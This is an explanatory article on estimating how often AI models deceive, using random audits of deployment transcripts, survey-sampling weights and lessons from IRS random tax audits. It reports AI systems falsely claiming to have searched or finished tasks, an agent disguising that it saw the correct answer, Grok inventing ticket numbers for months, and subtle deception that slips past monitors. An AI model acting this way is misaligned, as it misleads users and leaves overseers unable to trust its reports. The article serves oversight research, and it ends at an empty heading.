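# Random audits of AI deployment traffic as a way to measure deception

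## Why flagged cases cannot show how common deception is

A random audit of AI deployment traffic is a way to measure how often a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, deceives the people who use or oversee it. Reviewers closely examine a random sample of the model's real conversations and tasks, whether or not anything about them looked wrong. Tax authorities also audit some returns at random. AI companies mostly learn of deception when an automated check, a user or an employee flags something odd and somebody investigates. Cases found this way prove that a behaviour occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often it occurs and a worse guide to what the unnoticed cases look like.

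### Transcripts, monitors and flagged cases

In an invented example, a purchasing clerk asks an AI assistant whether a supplier holds a current safety certificate. The assistant has a search tool but doesn't use it, and replies that it has checked the registry and the certificate is valid until March. The full record of the exchange, called a transcript, contains the messages on both sides, any tool calls (here there are none) and, if the company keeps it, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. A reviewer might read in this chain of thought that the certificate is probably fine and a search would take too long. Deployment traffic, also called production traffic, is all the transcripts from a model's real use, as opposed to tests.

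Here, deception means output that contradicts the model's reasoning or the record and so misleads a user or overseer. The clerk's case qualifies because the record contains no search. If the assistant had run the search but misread the page and given the wrong month, that would have been a mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, defines deception in nearly the same way, as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took.

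People cannot read all the traffic of a large service, so companies use automated monitors, usually other language models, to read transcripts and flag suspicious ones. A monitor that compared the assistant's claim with the empty tool log would flag the clerk's transcript. The clerk might also call the registry and then report the transcript, which would make it a flagged case too.

Precision and recall measure how well a monitor detects deception. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive, and recall is the share of deceptive transcripts that the monitor flags. OpenAI used an internal set of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations to test a monitor that reads chains of thought, and estimated its precision at 81% and its recall at 84%. At those rates, about 19 of every 100 flagged conversations are not deceptive, and the monitor misses about 16 of every 100 deceptive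 ones.

Prevalence is the share of all transcripts that contain a given behaviour. If 50 transcripts in 10,000 contain a false claim to have searched, the prevalence of that behaviour is 0.5%. To calculate prevalence from flagged cases, an analyst needs the total number of transcripts and the monitor's precision and recall. The company can usually find the total easily. To estimate precision, somebody has to reread the flagged cases and count the false alarms. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on cases that the monitor did not flag. OpenAI could estimate it because the conversations in its test set were already labelled, but live traffic has no labels.

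### Everyday and strategic deception

The clerk's assistant deceived in a common way. OpenAI reports that its earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, or claimed to have finished tasks that it had not. Earlier models also tended to invent information when a browsing tool failed. OpenAI attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. If the grader is fallible, a confident false report can score better than an admission of failure. The model can therefore learn to make false reports without scheming, and the habit continues when it is deployed.

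Strategic deception serves one of the model's goals and is adapted to avoid being noticed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), treats it as deceptive when an agent erases evidence, discourages investigation or chooses methods that lower its risk of getting caught. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a commentary on METR's work, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to its task and then widened the confidence interval around its own estimate so that the result would not look implausibly precise. A reader of the finished answer would see a cautious estimate. The evidence of intent came partly from an analysis of the model's internal activity, which showed patterns associated with manipulation and avoiding suspicion.

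Whether a deception is strategic does not determine how hard it is to spot. An assistant that falsely claims to have run a test suite during a long coding job may fool everyone for months without having any strategy, while an agent that is deceiving strategically may write its whole plan in a chain of thought that a monitor reads.

### What it takes to enter a catalogue

A case appears in a published catalogue of AI deception only if someone looked closely at the transcript (selection by looking) and recognised the deception in it (selection by recognition). A monitor that skims all traffic does not remove selection by looking, because its flags determine which transcripts get a closer look, and it flags those that appear suspicious on a skim.

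Other industries reduce this problem by law. American aviation, for example, must report accidents and incidents, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI. No such general duty existed for intelligent systems, so the database started with incidents notorious enough for its collectors to notice.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, produced a more ambitious collection. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched the social network X for posts in which users showed AI systems misbehaving. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but they also include incidents that show only misalignment or only covertness. The collection therefore includes cases of AI systems deleting databases and ignoring stop commands, as well as lying.

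The search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It found 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, contained either a word suggestive of scheming or a word of shock, surprise or fear, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. An inexpensive language model discarded the plainly irrelevant posts, leaving 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these transcripts, but they are posts, and many contained no credible case. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each post from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required clear evidence and a scheming-related reading more plausible than a mundane one. Removing duplicates from the 895 posts that scored at least 5 left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly 5 and only one scored 8.

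The researchers could find only cases that users had already noticed and posted. To post one, a user had to review what the model had done, care enough to take a screenshot, have an account on X and be free to publish. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They say that confidentiality keeps professional developers from posting, that less technical users may not notice anything noteworthy, and that the incidents lean towards the dramatic. The collection has kept growing, but it is still skewed. According to Eastern Eye (2026), the observatory that now runs it has logged more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, and most of that year's cases came from software developers who use AI in their work.

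Flagged cases are selected for being recognisable at several points. The user must first recognise the deception. The search terms then favour users who were startled. Finally, the scoring model is instructed to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which is sensible for limiting false alarms. But a good deception can still plausibly be explained as a mundane error, so the rule increases precision while reducing recall, especially for subtle cases.

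The paper's examples of strategic deception, which it defines more broadly as misleading someone with untrue information for a misaligned goal, include two that the deceived user discovered. In one, a model posed as a different, more capable model for seven hours and then confessed. In the other, Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months inventing ticket numbers and review queues for a user's submissions and admitted it when confronted. But the paper records no clear case of unfaithful reasoning, where the written chain of thought differs from the process that really produced the answer, and suggests that such cases may be too subtle to notice outside experiments.

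The catalogue also lacks a denominator, because nobody knows how many interactions users had in those five months, including users who posted nothing. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first month and the last, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a greater propensity to scheme, wider use of agents, or changed reporting habits. Larger counts would not settle the question. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a report by the news outlet Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. But the number of deceptions among them is unknown, and the amount of traffic they came from is unstated.

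### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how far a catalogue of flagged cases can differ from the truth. Suppose ten million transcripts contain 1,000 clumsy deceptions and 1,000 subtle ones, a prevalence of 0.02%. Suppose also that monitoring, including any follow-up it triggers, catches 90% of the clumsy deceptions and 2% of the subtle ones.

| | Clumsy | Subtle | Clumsy share |
|---|---|---|---|
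| All ten million transcripts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Catalogue of caught cases | 900 | 20 | 98% |
| Random sample of 100,000 (expected) | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The distortion follows a simple rule. The ratio of clumsy to subtle cases in the catalogue equals the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two recalls:

clumsy : subtle in the catalogue = (1,000 / 1,000) × (0.90 / 0.02) = 45 : 1

The number of flagged cases is the number of actual cases multiplied by the fraction detected, and only that product is observed. Twenty flagged subtle cases could be 2% of 1,000, 20% of 100 or 0.1% of 20,000. If the 900 flagged clumsy cases are 90% of 1,000, the true clumsy share is 50%, about 91% or about 5%, respectively. The catalogue has the same 920 entries in all three scenarios, so studying them more carefully will not show which scenario is true.

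A single recall figure does not solve the problem either, because recall measured on one mix of deceptions may not hold for traffic with another. This monitor's recall is 46% over all 2,000 deceptions, but it would be 84% on a labelled set of 93 clumsy deceptions and 7 subtle ones. The example uses that split to match OpenAI's figure, so the match is not evidence of a flaw in OpenAI's test set, whose mix of easy and hard cases is unknown.

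If an auditor draws 100,000 transcripts at random, each deceptive transcript has the same 1% chance of selection, however well the deception works. The sample will therefore contain about ten clumsy and ten subtle cases, subject to chance variation. Random selection removes the bias that comes from where people happen to look. The auditor also knows how many transcripts were sampled, which is needed to calculate a rate and is missing from the posts on X.

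Random sampling does not remove selection by recognition. If the auditors ran the old monitor over their sample, they could expect to find nine clumsy cases and 0.2 subtle ones, so most samples would turn up no subtle cases. The denominator would be sound, but subtle deception would still look much rarer than it is. A random audit therefore also needs deep review, which puts more effort into each transcript than routine monitoring can, for example by checking each of the model's claims against the tool records. Reviewers who recognised every clumsy case and half of the subtle ones would find ten and five. Estimating how much subtle deception would get past even a deep review is harder, and random selection alone does not help with it.

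### Whether early deception is clumsy

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. Deception and overreach appear together in 25 of them, and in 5 the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. Readers of such catalogues may come away reassured that the deceptions of today's models look crude and easy to spot, so developers should get plenty of warning before anything worse arrives. METR's list is perhaps the best support for that view.

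Of the 44 cases, 18 come from METR's own capability tests, where staff picked the most interesting ones after what they call a quick and ad-hoc review of cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, chiefly Anthropic's, and companies shared the last two anonymously. An agent that erased the evidence would have been unlikely to appear in any of these sources, so an incident almost had to be catchable to make the list. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

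Defenders of the reassuring view can reasonably reply that agents vary in skill, so a population that often tried to blind its monitors should also produce botched attempts, which would be easy to catch. Few botched attempts in the record would then be some evidence of few attempts. But this inference relies on a guess about how often such attempts fail visibly, because a catalogue cannot supply that number.

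Trends in flagged cases can also mislead, because the count can fall when deception becomes harder to detect. Shaffer Shane and colleagues hope that a drift towards more sophisticated covert behaviour in their data could give warning before users lose the ability to detect it, and it might. But suppose that in the following year all 1,000 clumsy deceptions in the invented example become subtle, while traffic and monitoring stay the same. There are still 2,000 deceptions, but the catalogue shrinks from 920 cases to 40. A company that watched only its flagged cases would see a 96% fall and could easily mistake it for a success of its safety training. If reviewers of a random sample recognise half of the subtle cases, their expected count would fall only from 15 to 10.

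## How a random audit of transcripts is designed

Most of the design of a random audit comes from survey sampling, which government agencies use to estimate unemployment without interviewing everyone. The auditor defines the set of transcripts to draw from, chooses the unit to sample, and draws units at random. Reviewers then judge those units without seeing any flags, and the auditor weights the results and reports an interval. A larger sample does not correct a mistake in defining the set or choosing the unit.

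### The sampling frame

The sampling frame is the set of transcripts from which the auditor can draw. Statistics Canada's *Methodology of the Canadian Labour Force Survey* advises matching the frame to the target population, the group being studied, as closely as practical constraints allow. For an AI company, the target population might be everything a model did in March, and the frame would be the March logs the auditor can open.

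An audit's sampling frame can leave out much of a deployment's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI models, dated August 2025 to March 2026. Their main frame included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded Temporary Chats, employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex and the API, through which other companies build on the models. Some of these exclusions protect privacy, but the team also dropped all conversations with file attachments because its software could not process them. This matters for measuring deception because a model could misreport a contract that a user uploads for a summary, and no such case could enter the sample. The researchers say their rates best represent the filtered traffic.

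A transcript outside the sampling frame has no chance of selection, so no later calculation can recover it. Auditors should therefore state how much traffic they left out and what kind it was. Transcripts that were never part of the target, such as the company's own load tests, should not count as omissions.

### Turns, conversations, runs and users

An auditor can draw single turns (one reply by the model), whole conversations, agent runs or users. The choice changes the answer, sometimes enormously. Suppose 50 users each start 20 agent runs, and each run has 200 turns. That makes 1,000 runs and 200,000 turns, of which 200 turns are deceptive. The share of units with at least one deception then depends on how those 200 turns are distributed:

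| Unit | One deceptive turn in each of 200 runs, spread evenly over users | Twenty deceptive turns in each of 10 runs, all by one user |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Agent run | 20% | 1% |
| User | 100% | 2% |

All these figures are correct, and a company could truthfully publish whichever it preferred. If each turn carried the same independent chance q of deception, a run of m turns would contain at least one with probability

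1 − (1 − q)^m

which for q = 0.1% and m = 200 is about 18%. A one-turn chat with the same model has a probability of 0.1%. So when customers move from short chats to long agent runs, the rate per transcript can rise steeply although the model is no more deceptive per turn. Runs of this length are realistic: Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. For their ChatGPT estimates they drew turns uniformly, graded only the last assistant turn in each drawn excerpt, and reported rates per 100,000 turns.

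Content platforms face the same choice. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest measures the share of views that went to forbidden content. Pinterest counts views rather than posts because one post may have a million views and another none. The paper treats the share of users who saw at least one forbidden post as a separate measure.

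The unit also affects which runs are sampled. If an auditor picks turns at random and then reviews the whole run around each one, a 200-turn run is roughly 200 times as likely to be selected as a one-turn chat, so long runs are overrepresented. The auditor can avoid this by drawing from a list of runs, or correct it afterwards by weighting each run in inverse proportion to its length.

Reviewing several turns from one run saves effort, since the reviewer has to read the context anyway. Statistics Canada saves travel costs in a similar way, by sampling small areas first and then dwellings within them. But turns from the same run resemble each other, as neighbours do. If an agent falsely claims early on that its tests passed and repeats the claim 20 times, those 20 turns carry little more information about other runs than one would. Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with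 the design effect, which is the sampling variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For agents, it is probably best to sample whole runs and have reviewers mark each deceptive turn, because one sample then gives both the share of runs that contain deception and the share of turns that are deceptive.

### Drawing by chance, reviewing blind

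Statistics Canada's *Sample design* bases probability sampling on three principles: the units are chosen at random, every unit has a known and positive probability of selection, and the statistician can calculate those probabilities and use them in the estimates. Scrolling through logs and opening a few hundred "at random" satisfies none of these. One simple way to satisfy all three is to give each transcript a random number and keep the 5,000 transcripts with the smallest numbers. This also works on a live stream, because the software only has to store the current 5,000. Pinterest uses a version in which riskier posts tend to get smaller numbers, which makes them more likely to be selected.

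Reviewers should judge the sampled transcripts without knowing which ones the monitor flagged. The auditor removes the monitor's flags, scores and explanations, and shuffles flagged and unflagged transcripts into one queue. Reviewers still need everything else, including tool records and earlier turns, because the only evidence that a claim in turn 180 is false may be a result in turn 12.

### Weights and the meaning of "unbiased"

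In sampling, "unbiased" has a narrow meaning. Statistics Canada defines bias by imagining every sample that the same design could have produced, with an estimate from each. Bias is the average of those estimates minus the true value. An estimate is unbiased when, over repeated draws,

average of the estimates = true value for the frame

The equation applies only to the sampling frame, so an audit that excludes Codex can be unbiased without measuring deception in Codex. It also assumes that the reviewers judge every transcript correctly. Unbiasedness is a property of the procedure, so a single estimate can still be far from the true value.

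Auditors often want to draw some transcripts at a higher rate than others, and weighting keeps the estimate unbiased when they do. If transcript i had probability π_i of selection, and y_i is 1 when the reviewer finds deception and 0 otherwise, then

estimated number of deceptive transcripts = sum of y_i / π_i over the reviewed transcripts

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Dividing it by the number of transcripts in the frame gives the prevalence. In *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, Strief and Meeden recommend interpreting the weight 1/π_i as the number of units in the population that the sampled unit represents. A deceptive transcript drawn at a rate of 1 in 10 counts as 10, and one drawn at 1 in 198 counts as 198.

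An auditor can sample transcripts at different rates without biasing the estimated total of deceptive transcripts, as long as the rates are known and above zero. A deceptive transcript enters the sample with probability π and, if sampled, adds 1/π to the estimated total, so its expected contribution is π × (1/π) = 1 whatever its rate.

Penn State's *Unequal Probability Sampling*, a set of course notes, checks this on three farms that grow 11, 6 and 25 units of wheat, 42 in all. A statistician draws a farm twice, with replacement, using probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The weighted estimates of the total range from about 17 to 55. None equals 42, but their average, counting each sample by its probability, is exactly 42. Without weights, tripling the mean of the two draws would give 51 on average, because the largest farm is the most likely to be drawn.

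### Simple random, stratified and two-phase designs

In a simple random sample, every transcript has the same chance of being selected. The design is easy to explain, hard to get wrong, and needs no monitor. Williams and colleagues sampled uniformly so that they could use one sample for 20 categories of misbehaviour. The weakness of simple random sampling is that when deception is rare, nearly all the reviewed transcripts contain none. Williams and colleagues point out that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million, and they suggest stratified sampling for such cases.

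A stratified sample divides the frame into subgroups, called strata, and samples each one separately. The strata can be products, languages, lengths of run, or flagged and unflagged transcripts. Stratifying removes the sampling error that comes from drawing too many transcripts from one stratum by chance. The gain is largest when the strata's averages differ most, as formulas in lecture notes by Zhu (2023) show. A good monitor produces flagged and unflagged strata with very different averages.

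Two-phase sampling is useful when the information needed to stratify the transcripts does not exist yet. Lohr's *Two-Phase Sampling* recommends it when the quantity of interest is expensive to measure and a related one is cheap. In an audit, a cheap monitor reads the transcripts first, and deep review then samples from both the flagged and the unflagged ones. If the monitor reads all the traffic, the auditor knows the exact size of each stratum and can use the ordinary formulas for a stratified sample. If that is too expensive, the monitor can read a random sample of the traffic, but the auditor must then estimate the stratum sizes too. For example, if the monitor reads 100,000 of a million transcripts and flags 1,000, the auditor would estimate 10,000 flags in the full million, give or take about 600, and that error carries into the final estimate.

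Pinterest's system replaces the two strata with a sliding scale. A post's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from the models that enforce the site's rules, and a small constant keeps every post selectable. Posts with no score receive a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the sampling frame. The score affects only selection. A separate language model judges the sampled posts, and the estimate divides each result by that post's selection probability. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 over sampling by views alone.

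Dobi and colleagues also simulated a risk score that was getting worse. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while their intervals widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe deterioration. This is reassuring for an audit that relies on a monitor of unknown quality, since a bad monitor makes the result less precise but not wrong on average. Relying too heavily on the score also reduces precision. When they raised the score to the fourth power before computing the selection probabilities, the interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because violating posts with low scores then enter the sample very rarely and have huge weights when they do. In an audit for deception, the low-scoring cases are the ones that the monitor missed. Measuring them is much of the audit's purpose, and an auditor who favours suspicious transcripts too strongly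 will measure them poorly.

### An audit of a million transcripts

In a hypothetical two-phase audit, a monitor scans 1,000,000 transcripts and flags 10,000. Reviewers then examine 1,000 of the flagged transcripts and 5,000 of the unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Unflagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in the frame | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reviewed | 1,000 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Found deceptive | 300 | 5 | 305 |
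| Weight of each case | 10 | 198 | |
| Estimated deceptive | 3,000 | 990 | 3,990 |

The estimated prevalence is about 0.4%. The monitor's precision is 30%, and its recall is about 75% (3,000 / 3,990). An analyst who forgot the weights would divide 305 by 6,000, get 5.1%, and estimate about 51,000 deceptive transcripts, nearly thirteen times the weighted estimate.

The estimate of missed deceptions rests on only five cases, and one more or one fewer would change it by 198. The auditor should therefore report an interval. The usual approximation, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the sampling error), gives about 120 to 1,860. It assumes that errors are symmetric, which they are not when the count is this close to zero. An exact 95% interval avoids this assumption by using the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the deception rate at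 which reviewers would find five or more cases 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which they would find five or fewer 2.5% of the time. For 5 cases in 5,000, this gives about 320 to 2,300 missed deceptions among the 990,000 unflagged transcripts.

If the flagged total is 3,000, the monitor's recall is between about 57% and 90%. That range is wide, and narrowing it would require reviewing more transcripts, but it already rules out a recall as high as 99%.

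A simple random sample of 6,000 from the same traffic would contain about 24 deceptive transcripts, about 18 flagged and 6 unflagged. Its estimate of the total number of deceptive transcripts would have a standard error of about 810, compared with about 460 for the two-phase design. An auditor using a simple random sample would have to review roughly three times as many transcripts to match the two-phase design's precision. Nearly all of the two-phase design's advantage comes from estimating the number of flagged deceptive transcripts more precisely. The simple sample gives a slightly more precise estimate of the unflagged ones, because about 5,940 of its reviews would go to unflagged transcripts.

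A company that reviewed only flagged transcripts would report 3,000 deceptions and could not calculate recall. It also could not fill the gap by assuming that the 30% deception rate among flagged transcripts holds for the other 990,000. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, illustrates this mistake with a hypothetical tax agency that selects every return claiming more than $1,000 in charitable donations. An examiner passes the half that have proper receipts attached and audits the rest, which overstate their donations by 25% on average. Nobody records the receipts in the database, so an analyst who sees only the database wrongly assumes that the unaudited half overstated by 25% too.

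### Missing logs, short windows and visible flags

Every transcript drawn in the example was readable, but real logs have gaps, and the gaps are seldom random. A logging system that fails when a run crashes or grows too large will lose the longest runs, which contain the most opportunities to deceive. Suppose that 20,000 of a million transcripts are unreadable and that 0.4% of the rest are deceptive. If none of the unreadable transcripts is deceptive, the true prevalence is 0.39%, and if all of them are, it is 2.39%. Neither extreme is likely, but the unreadable transcripts make up 2% of the total, which is five times the rate of deception in the rest.

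Replacing each unreadable transcript with the next one on the list hides the problem and leaves the bias in place. A better method comes from surveys, where statisticians often draw a subsample of the people who did not respond and, as Lohr notes, treat it as a second phase of sampling. An auditor could draw 200 of the unreadable transcripts at random and try hard to rebuild them from the records of the tools the agent called, or from the customer's own copy. Even partial success would replace a guess about the missing group with some evidence.

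A sample describes only the period it came from. Williams and colleagues found that weekly rates of misbehaviour typically varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that shifting use may not fully explain this, because OpenAI was also editing system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and making other adjustments during those weeks. An auditor who samples two weeks in March should not present the result as the model's rate of deception for the year. Drawing a small sample every day takes no more work than drawing the same total number of transcripts in one fortnight. Pinterest samples daily and, when violations are very rare, can pool the days into weeks.

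Showing reviewers the monitor's flags can also cause an error that is harder to notice. In the worked example, only one in a thousand unflagged transcripts is deceptive, so reviewers who know a transcript is unflagged have good reason to expect no deception, and they will probably start to skim after a few hundred. If they overlooked two of the five deceptive transcripts among the unflagged ones, the estimate of missed deceptions would fall from 990 to 594, and the monitor's recall would appear to rise from 75% to 83%. Because this error makes the monitor look better, the team that built it has little reason to look for it.

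Removing the monitor's flag from the file may not hide it from reviewers, because the transcript will still show whether the monitor paused a run or sent the agent a warning. Auditors who cannot hide every trace of the monitor can still measure its influence on reviewers. They can attach false flags to a few randomly chosen transcripts and compare the verdicts with those of reviewers who saw the same transcripts without the flags. If a language model acts as reviewer, it should differ from the monitor, or it may miss the same cases. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models, partly so that a change in enforcement does not affect the measurement.

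## What tax authorities learned from random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has audited random samples of tax returns since at least the 1970s. A false return can look ordinary, and even a thorough audit may miss the falsehood. The IRS has therefore had to work out how to measure something its examiners often miss, and auditors of AI traffic face the same problem with deceptive transcripts.

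### Why the IRS audits returns that look honest

Most IRS audits are operational audits, for which the agency picks returns that probably understate the tax owed. In 2002 Erard counted more than 700,000 operational audits of individual returns a year, while the random audits of earlier decades had covered about 50,000 returns every three years or so. Auditing a suspicious return recovers more money on average than auditing a random one, so the government loses some revenue when examiners work on random returns.

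The IRS accepts that cost because random audits supply information that operational audits cannot. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists three main uses for the results: estimating the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time), estimating improper payments such as undeserved tax credits, and updating the models that choose returns for operational audits. Updating the models recovers some of the lost revenue. A model trained only on returns that an earlier model picked gets no information about the returns the earlier model did not pick. Erard notes that tax agencies often treat operational data as a random sample anyway, which can make them worse at choosing targets. An AI company that retrained its monitor only on flagged transcripts would make the same mistake.

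Most tax agencies avoid the expense of random audits and track a substitute, such as the share of revenue paid without enforcement. Erard points out that an agency could raise this share to 100% by ending enforcement. An AI company could likewise cut its count of flagged deceptions to zero by turning off its monitor.

For tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated a tax gap of $496 billion a year, about 15% of all federal tax owed. More than half of it, $278 billion, was income tax that individuals did not report on returns they filed on time. The IRS uses random audits to estimate this unreported tax.

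### How the IRS made its random audits lighter

The Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, which ran periodically through tax year 1988, examined about 50,000 individual returns per study. IRS officers went through each return line by line, in person. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Tax Gap* (2023) says taxpayers had to document every item, even when the IRS had no reason to suspect them. Many found this burdensome, and opposition in Congress led the IRS to adopt a different method in 2000. The dispute left a gap in the data between tax years 1988 and 2001. People who use AI systems may object to random audits too, though mainly because strangers would read their conversations.

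The replacement, the National Research Program, began with about 46,000 returns, according to Accounting Today's *National Research Program Provides Tax Gap Measure*. IRS and GAO documents give figures between 45,000 and 47,000. The IRS oversampled high-income returns so that researchers could draw valid conclusions about small but important groups.

The new programme cut the burden by having IRS staff check what they could before contacting anyone. They first collect the agency's own records and reports from third parties such as employers and banks. A reviewer called a classifier then compares these with the return and marks the items that an examiner must investigate. The IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) describes what happens next. If the return is simple, agrees with the records and seems complete, the IRS accepts it without contacting the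 taxpayer. If there are only a few simple questions, an examiner handles them by post, fax or telephone. For more complicated returns, the taxpayer meets an examiner at an IRS office, or a revenue agent conducts a field audit and may visit the taxpayer's business.

These audits are still deeper than operational ones. Classifiers always mark certain items that third-party records cannot verify, and examiners can widen the audit if something makes them suspicious. GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) found that the IRS was carrying out the first study as planned and had closed some of its first 3,651 cases without contacting the taxpayer or after a limited audit. An auditor of AI transcripts could similarly save effort by quickly confirming claims that match the tool records and spending the time saved on claims that no record can confirm.

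The samples have shrunk since then. From tax year 2006 the IRS drew between 12,500 and 14,200 returns a year and combined several years for its estimates. Citing declining resources, it cut the sample to 3,400 in 2016 and 4,000 in 2017. The 2016 sample covered only returns that involved certain tax credits. If nothing else changes, a cut from 14,200 returns to 4,000 makes the margin of error about 1.9 times as wide. Estimates for smaller groups also become less precise. The programme used to include more than 2,500 returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, and now includes fewer than 500 a year.

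To get more from small samples, the IRS began using AI models to help choose them. For tax year 2019, it drew 4,000 returns in the old way and 4,000 using models that predict the risk and size of misreporting. For the second group, it first drew 1,500 returns at random from subgroups based on how much the returns might reveal about new or recently unseen types of misreporting, giving every return some chance of selection. It then chose 2,500 of the remaining returns, favouring those likely to produce a large change in tax. Only the first 1,500 can represent all taxpayers on their own. In 2020, with a pandemic backlog, the IRS drew only that part of the sample. GAO criticised the IRS for dropping the old method before evaluating the new one.

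The recommendations page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) says that by August 2025 the IRS had documented how it builds, runs and updates the selection models, but had put work on a process for validating them on hold because of competing priorities. The IRS was also developing a new way to estimate what examiners miss, for a tax gap report due in summer 2026. The Tax Policy Center's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* criticises the delay in publishing the estimates but says that the IRS research programme is still in force.

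The IRS said in its fiscal 2027 budget request that it was expanding its use of AI to identify high-risk cases more precisely. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* reports that audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more fell from 6,786 in fiscal 2025 to 2,264 in fiscal 2026. The fewer operational audits the IRS does, and the more narrowly it targets them, the less they show about other taxpayers and the more important a small random sample becomes.

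### Estimating what every examiner missed

In a 1976 study, IRS examiners audited returns without seeing third-party reports of income, and the agency later compared those reports with the examiners' findings. Of the unreported income that appeared in those reports, examiners had missed $2.28 for every $1 they found, so their recall, measured in dollars, was about 30% (1 / 3.28). The IRS then began to multiply the income that examiners found without such reports, typically by 3.28. The comparison could cover only income that third parties had reported, which may exclude cash paid to a plumber.

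In the late 1980s the economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a method, called detection-controlled estimation, that does not need an outside record. It starts from a simple relation:

amount found = true unreported amount × share that the examiner detects

A single audit, like a catalogue of flagged cases, shows only the amount of wrongdoing multiplied by the share that was detected. Comparing examiners helps separate the two. If two examiners audit many similar returns and one finds twice as much evasion, the other has probably missed at least half.

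The IRS applies the idea in four steps:

1. Analysts model the misreporting. One equation gives the probability that a taxpayer misreported an item, and another gives the likely amount.
2. They model detection with a further equation that includes the type of examiner, the examiner's experience and a separate term for each examiner. An examiner must usually have audited at least 15 returns with that kind of income to get a separate term.
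3. They estimate what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return.
4. They assign the missing income to particular returns by chance. If a return has a 10% probability of undetected income, the computer adds the predicted amount in about one run in ten. The analysts make ten such data sets, calculate the tax due in each and average the results.

In the last step, the analysts could instead have multiplied each probability by the predicted amount. That would have spread the total unrealistically, giving nearly every return a little undetected income.

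Comparing examiners can correct for some being worse than others, but not for income they all miss. Suppose three examiners each audit 20 comparable returns from plumbers and find an average of $6,000, $4,500 and $3,000 of unreported income per return. The average over all 60 returns is $4,500. If the best examiner finds everything, the true average is $6,000, and the IRS should multiply its findings by 1.33. But if even the best examiner finds only half, the true average is $12,000, and the audit results would be the same.

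The official adjustment is much larger than the one in this example. GAO reports that it raised the individual underreporting gap for 2014 to 2016 from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. In other words, the IRS estimates that its examiners missed nearly half of the underreporting, even in its most thorough general audits. The increase differed widely by source of income, as these IRS estimates show:

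| Source of the tax gap | As examiners found it ($bn) | After adjustment ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Wages, salaries and tips | 3 | 7 |
| Sole proprietors, excluding farms | 34 | 80 |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 |
| Capital gains | 4 | 18 |
| All sources of income | 70 | 191 |
| Credits, deductions and everything else | 75 | 87 |
| Total | 145 | 278 |

The adjustment multiplied the gap from unreported income by about 2.7 but hardly changed the rest of the gap. This makes sense because examiners can see a claimed credit on the return, while hidden income does not appear there.

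Although the adjustment accounts for almost half of the final figure, GAO found that the IRS had not analysed why its examiners miss so much. The researchers who calculated it gave no feedback to the division whose examiners did the audits, and officials in that division were unfamiliar with the method. GAO suggested checking whether how much examiners miss varies with their experience or pay grade, which could show where better training would help.

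IRS researchers told GAO that they did not know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. It could be too low if every examiner misses some kinds of misreporting, or too high if some examiners wrongly disallow honest claims and the model counts their mistakes as skill. A pilot study suggests that examiners in the same division do miss some of the same problems. Specialists in wealthy taxpayers reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different potential problems from those identified by the division that conducts the random audits. Comparing that division's examiners with each other cannot reveal problems that all of them miss.

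### Sophisticated evasion in random samples

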